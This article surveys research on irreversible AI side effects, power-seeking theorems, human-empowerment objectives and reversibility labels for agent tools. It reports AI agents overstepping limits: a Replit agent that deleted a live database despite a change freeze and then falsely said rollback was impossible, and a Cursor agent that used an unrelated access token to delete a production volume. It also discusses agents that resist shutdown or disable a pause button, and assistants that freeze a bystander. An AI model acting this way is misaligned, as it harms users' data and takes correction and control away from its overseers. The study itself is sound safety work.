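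If the agent archives the copy at the end of every job and never needs to restore it, archiving also scores 1, although the agent could undo it in one move. The classifier can't distinguish events that usually happen in one order from events that can only happen in that order. Office work has many of the first kind. People write drafts before final versions and open tickets before closing them, yet they can go back to a draft or reopen a ticket. This error makes an agent too cautious. Limiting the comparison to nearby moments adds to the error, because it excludes any recovery that takes longer than the limit.

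Plaut and colleagues note that Grinsztajn's method has a theoretical basis but no formal guarantee on regret. Xie and colleagues tested a version of the method that triggers a reset when the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck. This version needed significantly more resets than their own method on the two robot-arm tasks, and it learned much less per reset on a running task.

### Getting more from each request for help

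PAINT, the method that did better in these tests, uses a few labels from people. Xie and colleagues call a state irreversible if the agent can't get from it back to the part of the environment where it started, although a person can still put it there. One label can determine many others, because every state after an irreversible one in the same run is also irreversible, and every state before a reversible one is also reversible.

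A person therefore only has to find the point where the run went wrong. They check the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a run of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 checks. The labels are used to train a classifier, and the agent asks for help when the classifier's estimate of the chance that its state is reversible falls below 50 percent. The agent also receives a lower reward in states labelled irreversible than the task can ever give, so it learns to avoid them.

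| Simulated task | What the agent can't undo | Labels used | Resets requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | None (automatic every 500 steps) |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

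Earlier methods would have needed labels for all 200,000 states visited in the maze and all three million in the running task. On the robot-arm tasks, PAINT requested help about once every 25,000 steps, and less often as training went on.

The classifier can mistake reversible states for irreversible ones, and irreversible states for reversible ones. In the maze, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the agent on the path. It would be a serious fault in an agent meant to preserve options, because that agent would avoid most of the maze. The second error is more dangerous. If the agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, and the agent then stays stuck without asking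 for help.

With PAINT, the agent also still makes irreversible mistakes and learns from them. In the maze, it keeps moving at random after it predicts that it is trapped, to collect more examples. Learning was slower when the researchers removed this step. This is a sensible way to train a robot if a person can fix its mistakes, such as by picking up a dropped mug, but not if the robot might injure someone, such as by dropping the mug on a child.

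### SafeLife

These methods try to identify irreversible actions directly, but attainable utility preservation only requires an agent to learn how its actions affect its ability to pursue other goals. The agent might therefore avoid irreversible damage without ever classifying it as irreversible. The small grids had only dozens of states, so it was unclear whether this would work in a larger world.

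*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test for this based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. An agent walks around the grid creating and destroying living cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing red cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns nearby, many of which are so fragile that one careless step can destroy them.

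The side-effect score compares the final arrangement of green cells with the arrangement that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It measures how far cells would have to move, and how many would have to appear or vanish, to turn one arrangement into the other. Some levels contain "spawners" that create yellow cells at random, so the benchmark averages over 1,000 later states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without them. The agent never receives this score during training.

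Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting value. The penalty gave some protection in static levels. In levels with spawners, it led agents to destroy new yellow patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state. The starting-state baseline causes the same interference in the sushi example.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. Random goals had worked on small grids but would have taken far too long to learn in a world with billions of states, so the goal came from the agent's own observations. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to score well on that goal, then 3.9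 million learning its real task, with a penalty for changing how well it could do on the auxiliary goal.

The table compares the result with an ordinary agent that had no penalty. Training on the third task took a million steps longer.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
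| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

The higher rewards are surprising for a safety measure. The researchers suspect that their penalty also happened to guide the agent towards its task. With the simple penalty on changed cells, the agent caused fewer side effects on the second and third tasks than it did with their method, but it earned less reward, and usually none near spawners.

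Turner and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why their penalty is small for reversible changes. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, and a goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the goal's attainable utility can differ between the states by at most (1 − γ<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − γ). With their discount γ of 0.97, this is 4.7 for a change the agent can undo in five steps, while a permanent loss can reduce attainable utility by up to 33.3. The agent could therefore push crates around and incur little penalty, whereas the simple penalty discouraged such moves.

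The results are less stable than the table suggests. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than using one, which reversed the result on small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on a wider variety of levels, and a heavier penalty eventually made the agent stop moving. When the researchers replaced the learned goal with a random formula applied to the agent's view, side effects fell by 48 percent near spawners but hardly at all when the agent was removing red cells.

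They think one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once. But they tested the agents on their training levels, and the penalty doesn't prevent damage while an agent is still learning.

### Knowing before trying

All of these agents began without knowing what a vase or a file is. A language model has read about many things that people could not undo, so it may recognise from a description alone that a client can't unread an email. The two-button example requires this kind of outside knowledge. Such knowledge could also reduce the need for a mentor, since Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent given a store of examples at the start would not have to ask about every region of an unfamiliar world.

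None of the experiments described here measured how accurately a language model can make such judgements, and a single accuracy figure would not be enough to rely on. Suppose one action in 100 is irreversible, and a model classifies 95 percent of both kinds correctly. In 10,000 actions, it would miss five irreversible ones and give 590 warnings, of which 495 would be false. If an agent asked a person about every warning, most of its questions would be about reversible actions. Whether five misses were acceptable would depend on what those actions destroyed.

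General knowledge also leaves out local facts. A model may know that offices usually back up their files, but not whether anyone backed up this folder last night. The folder can look the same either way, just as the two worlds look the same before the agent presses a button, so the agent has to check the backup or ask someone before it deletes the original.

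## Whose options should be preserved?

An agent that asks before it deletes a file leaves the choice with the user. Relative reachability and attainable utility don't measure this directly, because they measure what the agent itself can still do. This difference often doesn't matter, since an intact vase keeps options open for the agent and everyone else in the room. But when the user wants to switch the agent off, preserving the agent's options conflicts with preserving the user's, as with the factory robot that hides from its designers.

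### How often the conflict arises

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how often an agent's goal gives it a reason to protect its own options. They measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER in state s = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)].

V<sub>R</sub>(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from s under reward function R, with later rewards discounted by γ. E averages over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

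If each state of the folder has a random reward between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, POWER is about equal to the average best score worked out earlier for random goals: 5/6 in A or B, 3/4 in C and 1/2 in E. Archiving the working copy leaves POWER almost unchanged, because the agent can undo that in one step.

An agent that seeks POWER therefore has a reason to avoid much of the damage that impact penalties are meant to prevent. The paper suggests, for instance, that most goals make it optimal not to break a vase straight away. Unfortunately, such an agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

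Suppose the user is about to switch the agent off, and "off" is a sixth state that the agent can never leave. If the agent blocks the switch, it can settle in any of the five folder states. There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to the six states. To maximize its long-run average reward, the agent must accept shutdown in the 120 assignments where "off" has the highest reward and block the switch in the other 600.

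Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many reassignments favour it as oppose it. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown, provided it has other places to settle. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score. For agents that discount the future, the proof needs the stricter condition that the futures open after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after the other.

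The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite, fully observable world, but do not show that such agents take power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

Later work relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour. Turner extended the results to any decision procedure that designers can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings, and found that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid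 shutdown in a new situation.

### From random goals to trained systems

Philosophers dispute how much these proofs show about real systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting the ways to reassign an agent's values among outcomes doesn't show which goals the agent is likely to have. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping those values produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reassignments that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Thorstad thinks training can also shape an agent's goals, though imperfectly.

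He also shows that the count depends on how shutdown is represented in the model. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With ten such states in the folder example, the highest of 15 rewards falls in Dreamland two times out of three, so most assignments favour going there. If agents behaved this way, designers could easily fix the problem by adding such states. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states amount to the same thing, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Measures of lost options had the same problem with the ten formats of the summary.

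Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent whose goal is to save the whales can also want to be in a good position to achieve it. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent fewer others to interact with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the original claim. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice makes available everything another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to make the first choice. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such an agent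 will choose.

His proof compares two kinds of influence over five possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other four equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 3/7 and leaves the rest at 1/7 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out instead of facing a 1/7 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it can get that outcome with a chance of 3/7 instead of 1/4. Neither option gives more power in a sense that applies to both agents.

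The difficulty matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be much harder to predict in a world of many competing actors, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

The theorems therefore give designers a reason to limit how far an agent protects its own options, but they don't establish how likely a particular trained system is to resist shutdown. Tarsney also points out that one party can have power without reducing another's. If a group of friends orders a pizza and each would accept whatever anyone else suggested, they all have complete power over the toppings. They compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

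### Measuring what people can do

Designers could instead have an agent protect people's options. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment (how much their choices determine what happens next) behaved like an adversary, while agents that maximised it were helpful. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals and ignores people's mistakes. They propose a different measure of human power and an AI system that tries to increase it.

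They begin with a person's chance of attaining each possible goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person would count as having what they want, and

capability for a goal = 1 if the goal is already met, and otherwise γ<sub>h</sub> × the average capability one step later,

where γ<sub>h</sub> is a discount for delay. The average depends on how the AI behaves and on a model of how a person with that goal would behave, including their errors, their habits and what they expect others to do. The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has. It works out the capability for every goal on the list and combines them:

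individual power = log<sub>2</sub> Σ (capability for each goal)<sup>ζ</sup>.

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. The table leaves out the discount and any goal that is already met.

| What the person can attain | Power if ζ = 1 | Power if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, with certainty | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Either of two goals, with certainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any of four goals, each with a chance of one half | 1 bit | 0 bits |
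| Four goals, each with a chance of one quarter whatever the person does | 0 bits | −2 bits |

With ζ = 2, four certain goals contribute 1 each, for a total of 4, and log<sub>2</sub> 4 is 2. Four goals with a one-half chance each contribute a quarter each, for a total of 1, and log<sub>2</sub> 1 is 0. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They suggest 2 because it makes the first row, where the person decides everything, the exact opposite of the last row, where the outcome is random.

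Modelling people's limits changes what the AI should offer them. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other single item. With ζ = 2, a menu of five items gives them 1.8 bits and a menu of 19 gives them 2.4, but a menu of 100 gives them only 1.5 because they so often pick the wrong item. Heitzig and Potham's AI would therefore offer about 19 items, whereas an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

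The next formula combines the power I<sub>h</sub> of each person h into a total for the population:

aggregate power = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ × I<sub>h</sub></sup>.

A higher ξ gives more weight to people with little power. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits of power each have an aggregate power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the aggregate is about −0.09, even though the total is still 4 bits. Gains to some people can't always make up for another person's loss. For example, if ξ is 3 and eight people have 1 bit each, an AI that takes one person's bit lowers the aggregate no matter how much power it gives the other seven.

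Finally, the AI looks ahead:

long-term power = −log<sub>2</sub> E[(Σ γ<sub>r</sub><sup>k</sup> × 2<sup>−η × P<sub>k</sub></sup>)<sup>ρ</sup>],

where P<sub>k</sub> is aggregate power after k steps, the sum covers all future steps, and γ<sub>r</sub> is the AI's own discount. A higher η gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a higher ρ gives more weight to the possibility of bad futures. Nothing in these formulas counts the AI's own options, so the AI has a reason to protect them only if they help people.

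### Confirming orders and accepting a pause

In one of Heitzig and Potham's small models, a person wants the AI to take one of two final actions and gives the wrong response 10 percent of the time. The AI can obey at once or ask for confirmation, starting again if the person doesn't confirm. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the person's capability is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the AI asks once. This result assumes that the AI's objective includes only the person's immediate power and that the AI can commit itself in advance to obeying. Heitzig and Potham also give a less formal reason for caution, which is that an irreversible action takes away the person's ability to change their mind.

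In another model, the AI can disable both its pause button and its destroy button. In the numerical example, the person has 90 bits of power without the AI's help and 100 bits with it. The pause button adds about one bit because the person can now pursue each of their other goals with the AI either paused or running, but the person loses ten bits while the AI is paused. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in 11. It disables the destroy button unless the chance that the person would use it is negligible, because the person would permanently lose the AI's help.

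The AI therefore accepts a pause only under certain conditions, and it is most likely to refuse when people depend on it heavily or want to pause it often. Someone who wants to shut it down is no better off than with the agents in the theorems, even though this AI would block the off switch to protect people's options rather than its own.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction can expect to achieve more of that goal when people are less likely to override it. A goal of human welfare rules out destroying people, but it doesn't rule out arranging things so that they never use their override. Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the agent's incentive to prevent overrides but not its size, and that the incentive can reverse if the agent is unsure what its goal should be. Heitzig and Potham's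 AI gives the pause button some value as an option, but it doesn't treat a press as evidence that its measure of power is wrong, even though a wrong measure may be why the person pressed it.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Early assistants based on empowerment served one simulated person, and most experiments included no one else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. In a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. An assistant can move the boxes that get in their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps and others to help the user reach their current goal. Neither kind received any reward for helping the bystander or avoiding harm to them.

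The experiment used 400 random layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under an assistant acting at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment under the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
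|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96 percent may arise because an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can eliminate by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already treats the bystander's movements as random, so an assistant that uses it has less to gain from stopping them.

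The assistants also got in the way without freezing anyone. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. That counts as disempowerment partly because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander.

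These percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for real assistants. The layouts block the user in at the start so that they need help, and the paper's definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. The comparison between objectives is still informative, because an assistant's effect on the bystander depended heavily on which objective it used to help the user.

Reachability measures could miss some of this harm. Yang and colleagues point out that a person may still be able to reach a place only because somebody else takes them there. If an assistant decides when every door opens, the bystander may still get through all of them, but their choices have less influence over where they go.

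The researchers also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, using 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, but say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise, and that an assistant may not know what every bystander can do.

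### Whose power, and power to do what?

Heitzig and Potham's formula settles the first question by favouring whoever has the least power. They acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that each individual has some minimal rights. Designers still have to choose ξ and decide who counts. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1, and adding a third person with 2 bits lowers it to about 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. The problem doesn't arise while the population is fixed, as it is in Heitzig and Potham's small models. They expect difficulties of this kind in very large settings and compare them to those in welfare economics.

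The measure also depends on the AI's model of how people behave. Suppose the AI estimates that someone can attain any of four goals 90 percent of the time, when the real figure is 50 percent. It credits them with 1.7 bits when they have none, so it has little reason to help. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which the AI's training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. They have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, which limits the damage from such errors. They also call for independent attempts to break the approach. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, includes a learning experiment in a grid world. Both papers say the approach still needs testing with real people.

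Even an AI with an accurate model of people might mislead them, because it can raise their capabilities by changing what they believe. If people would cooperate only because they wrongly expected others to, the AI might encourage that false belief. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any difference between people's beliefs about each other and its own model of them.

A person's measured power includes everything they can do with the AI's help, so people could score highly while becoming unable to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to have the AI assume that it might break down or turn against people. For example, suppose the AI can set things up in one of two ways:

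- The person can attain 64 goals with its help but only two if it fails.
- The person can attain 16 goals with its help and eight if it fails.

With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1 and a single future moment, the AI prefers the second arrangement if the assumed chance of failure is above 1 in 9. The remedy works only if the designers set that chance high enough. Setting it too low would allow people to keep slowly losing skills, which is a form of gradual disempowerment.

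The list of goals raises the old problem of options that nobody wants. Someone who can have a single document in any of ten fonts has 3.3 bits of power if each font is a separate goal, while someone who can choose among four different documents has only 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may have many more variations than others and that someone could manipulate the list. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state as a goal. Designers then don't have to write a list, but the ten fonts still count as ten goals if the model represents them as separate states.

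Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the AI learns about the person. Unwanted fonts would then count for very little. They left these weights out of the main proposal because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behavior. Designers could control how much the AI relies on what people seem to want, from not at all to completely, by adjusting how quickly it learns and forgets. The more it relies on its guesses, the less it protects options that someone will want only after they change their mind.

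## How well can the actions of today's software agents be classified and undone?

Companies already let AI agents work on live databases, files and customer accounts. Whether anyone can reverse an agent's mistake depends on backups, permissions and the design of the tools. In two well-documented cases, a loss that looked permanent to the customer turned out to be recoverable.

### Two deleted databases

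In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service writes software from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database. The database held 1,206 records about executives and a similar number of company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's own company. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible.

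This was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin said the rollback had worked after all. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Both accounts could be true if he used Replit's rollback function. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback covers database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demo, but that Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work.

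The second case began on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to order the hosting company Railway to delete a storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups kept with the volume. He was left with a three-month-old copy, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

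Railway had restored the deleted data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who set up none of their own, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. But restoring the data could not undo the disruption on the Saturday in between, when renters arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent that day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

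Both losses were reversible, but not by everyone involved. PocketOS could not reverse its loss on its own, but Railway could. How the agent deleted the data also mattered. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same command sent through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

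In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asks for help after a database command wiped a business's bookings and financial records, hoping for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told on the company's forum that Railway can restore a deleted volume but can't roll back a command run inside a working database unless backups of that database exist. For the business, the two kinds of loss are much the same. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's log files.

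The two agents made opposite mistakes. Replit's agent described a reversible deletion as final. The PocketOS agent, when Crane asked it later, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but in any case the agent had not checked what the volume contained.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling each of an agent's tools in advance with a Reversibility Class, from R0 to R4, so that the agent doesn't have to guess how reversible an action is. They applied draft labels to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software.

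| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
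| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion met the first condition, because Railway had a copy, but not the second. The budget in R2 works like the cost limits that Canonaco and colleagues set on recovery, except that someone has to estimate the cost by hand.

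Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4, and only 49 are in the two classes that a simple undo or refund would cover. These figures count tools rather than uses, and each tool's basic label reflects the worst thing it can do, so they don't show that most changes agents make are irreversible. A tool that accepts any database command gets a severe label even if an agent uses it mainly for harmless queries, although extra rules can lower the class for particular commands.

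Many MCP tools carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes and could compare the results with their own classifications for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 tools. The hints gave a more severe class for 85 of these and a less severe class for 33. Ten tools with read-only hints were in R4. No hint could produce R2, because MCP has no way to indicate that a refund or correction is available.

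The disagreements would change when an agent asks for approval. If it needs approval for tools rated R2 or higher, an agent using the hints would ask about 41 tools that are rated below R2 in the registry, and would not ask about 20 that are rated R2 or higher there.

The registry's labels could be wrong too. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had suggested in batches, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The review cut the number of sampled tools in R1 from 31 to two and raised the number in R4 from 34 to 65. Waghmare and Sufi say the figures don't measure accuracy, since the only reviewer was a co-author who had seen the AI's suggestions. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which are rare in the registry and may be harder to label.

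They attribute many of the differences to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether anyone outside has seen the change. A tool's maker can't know either of these things, because both depend on where a customer installs the tool. An office could truthfully put the editing tool in R1 if it saves every file before an edit, but not if it saves none.

### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

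Zhai and colleagues use a similar scheme with four classes, but disagree with Waghmare and Sufi about email. They call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later, because deleting it doesn't make its readers forget it.

Each view suits a different kind of email. A correction is enough if the message gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained a patient's medical record. A single label for "send email" will therefore be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Waghmare and Sufi also treat a notification differently when it is only a by-product of another action. If moving a calendar entry alerts the guests, they classify the move by whether the agent can restore the calendar. They accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

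Compensating for an action always involves some loss. Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes their instructions while an agent is working. If the agent has already booked a ticket that the new instructions rule out, it has to pay the cancellation fee, however well it plans. If it has already done something irreversible that conflicts with the new instructions, it can't fully satisfy them. These results follow from the definitions of the classes, so they don't show how large the losses are. They do imply that designers who want to reduce the losses have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation command or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

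Zhai and colleagues also show how an agent can limit the damage when instructions change. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, keeps everything before it, and undoes or compensates for what it can from that action onward. In 1,008 simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting over while wasting about a fifteenth as many steps.

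### When restoring the past erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether an agent's edit can be undone without losing a colleague's later work. They edited a file, added a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to undo only the first edit. Copying back the version saved before the first edit erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A more careful method compared that saved version with the file after each edit. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

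The same thing happened with other tools. In Git, which tracks versions of code, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Replit's rollback has the same drawback on a larger scale, because according to its guide it discards every change since the checkpoint, including the user's own.

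A label for the same action may also be right in one program and wrong in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and tried to reopen them, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

These tests show that a designer who promises that an agent can undo its work needs to test the recovery with other people's changes present. Waghmare and Sufi ran only small tests, chosen to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use.

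### Looking for a way back before acting

A label gives the same answer every time unless someone has written a rule for the exception. POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, instead takes account of the current state of the records when it searches its hand-written list of remedies. The author of the list also sets the scores:

- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in it, which is at most 1.
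- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects what it fails to restore.
- An action that uses something up for good or affects the outside world scores 0.

POLAR gives a whole recovery the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. Suppose the author is fully confident that an airline booking can be cancelled. If the author rates the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.1, booking scores 0.9 and POLAR allows it. If the loss is 0.3, booking scores 0.7 and POLAR blocks it. Because only the lowest score counts, a recovery that requires ten cancellations with a loss of 0.1 each still scores 0.9, although the user would pay ten fees.

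Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, measuring the average reward, which reflects how well the agent completed its tasks. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the reward of the four weaker models by between 0.11 and 0.18 but lowered that of the two stronger ones by 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, it lowered the reward of five of the six models, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR raised the reward in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type.

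One likely reason is that POLAR blocks changes whether or not the customer wants them. A customer may want a change to an order that can't be undone, and an agent that always refuses has failed. Weaker models may gain more because more of the changes they attempt are mistakes. Kang and colleagues caution that the reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and that the gains might have come from blocking more actions in general rather than from searching for a way to undo them. They also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, which would address the main problem, but they have no comparative results for it.

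### Recovering when a connection fails

An agent can also do damage because it doesn't know whether its last action worked. Suppose it charges a customer for a subscription and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle this kind of fault.

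They ran each task in pairs that started identically, one without a fault and one with it. This makes it possible to separate agents that can't do the task from agents that can do it but can't cope with the fault:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded / pairs in which the run without a fault succeeded.

The main test used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 tasks such as wire transfers and database changes. Without faults, they succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs, or 83.5 percent. In the 2,406 corresponding runs with a lost confirmation, they recovered in 1,124, or 46.7 percent. A recovery required completing the task and producing every effect exactly once. Despite its name, the benchmark therefore tests whether an agent avoids making another mistake, not whether it can undo one it has already made.

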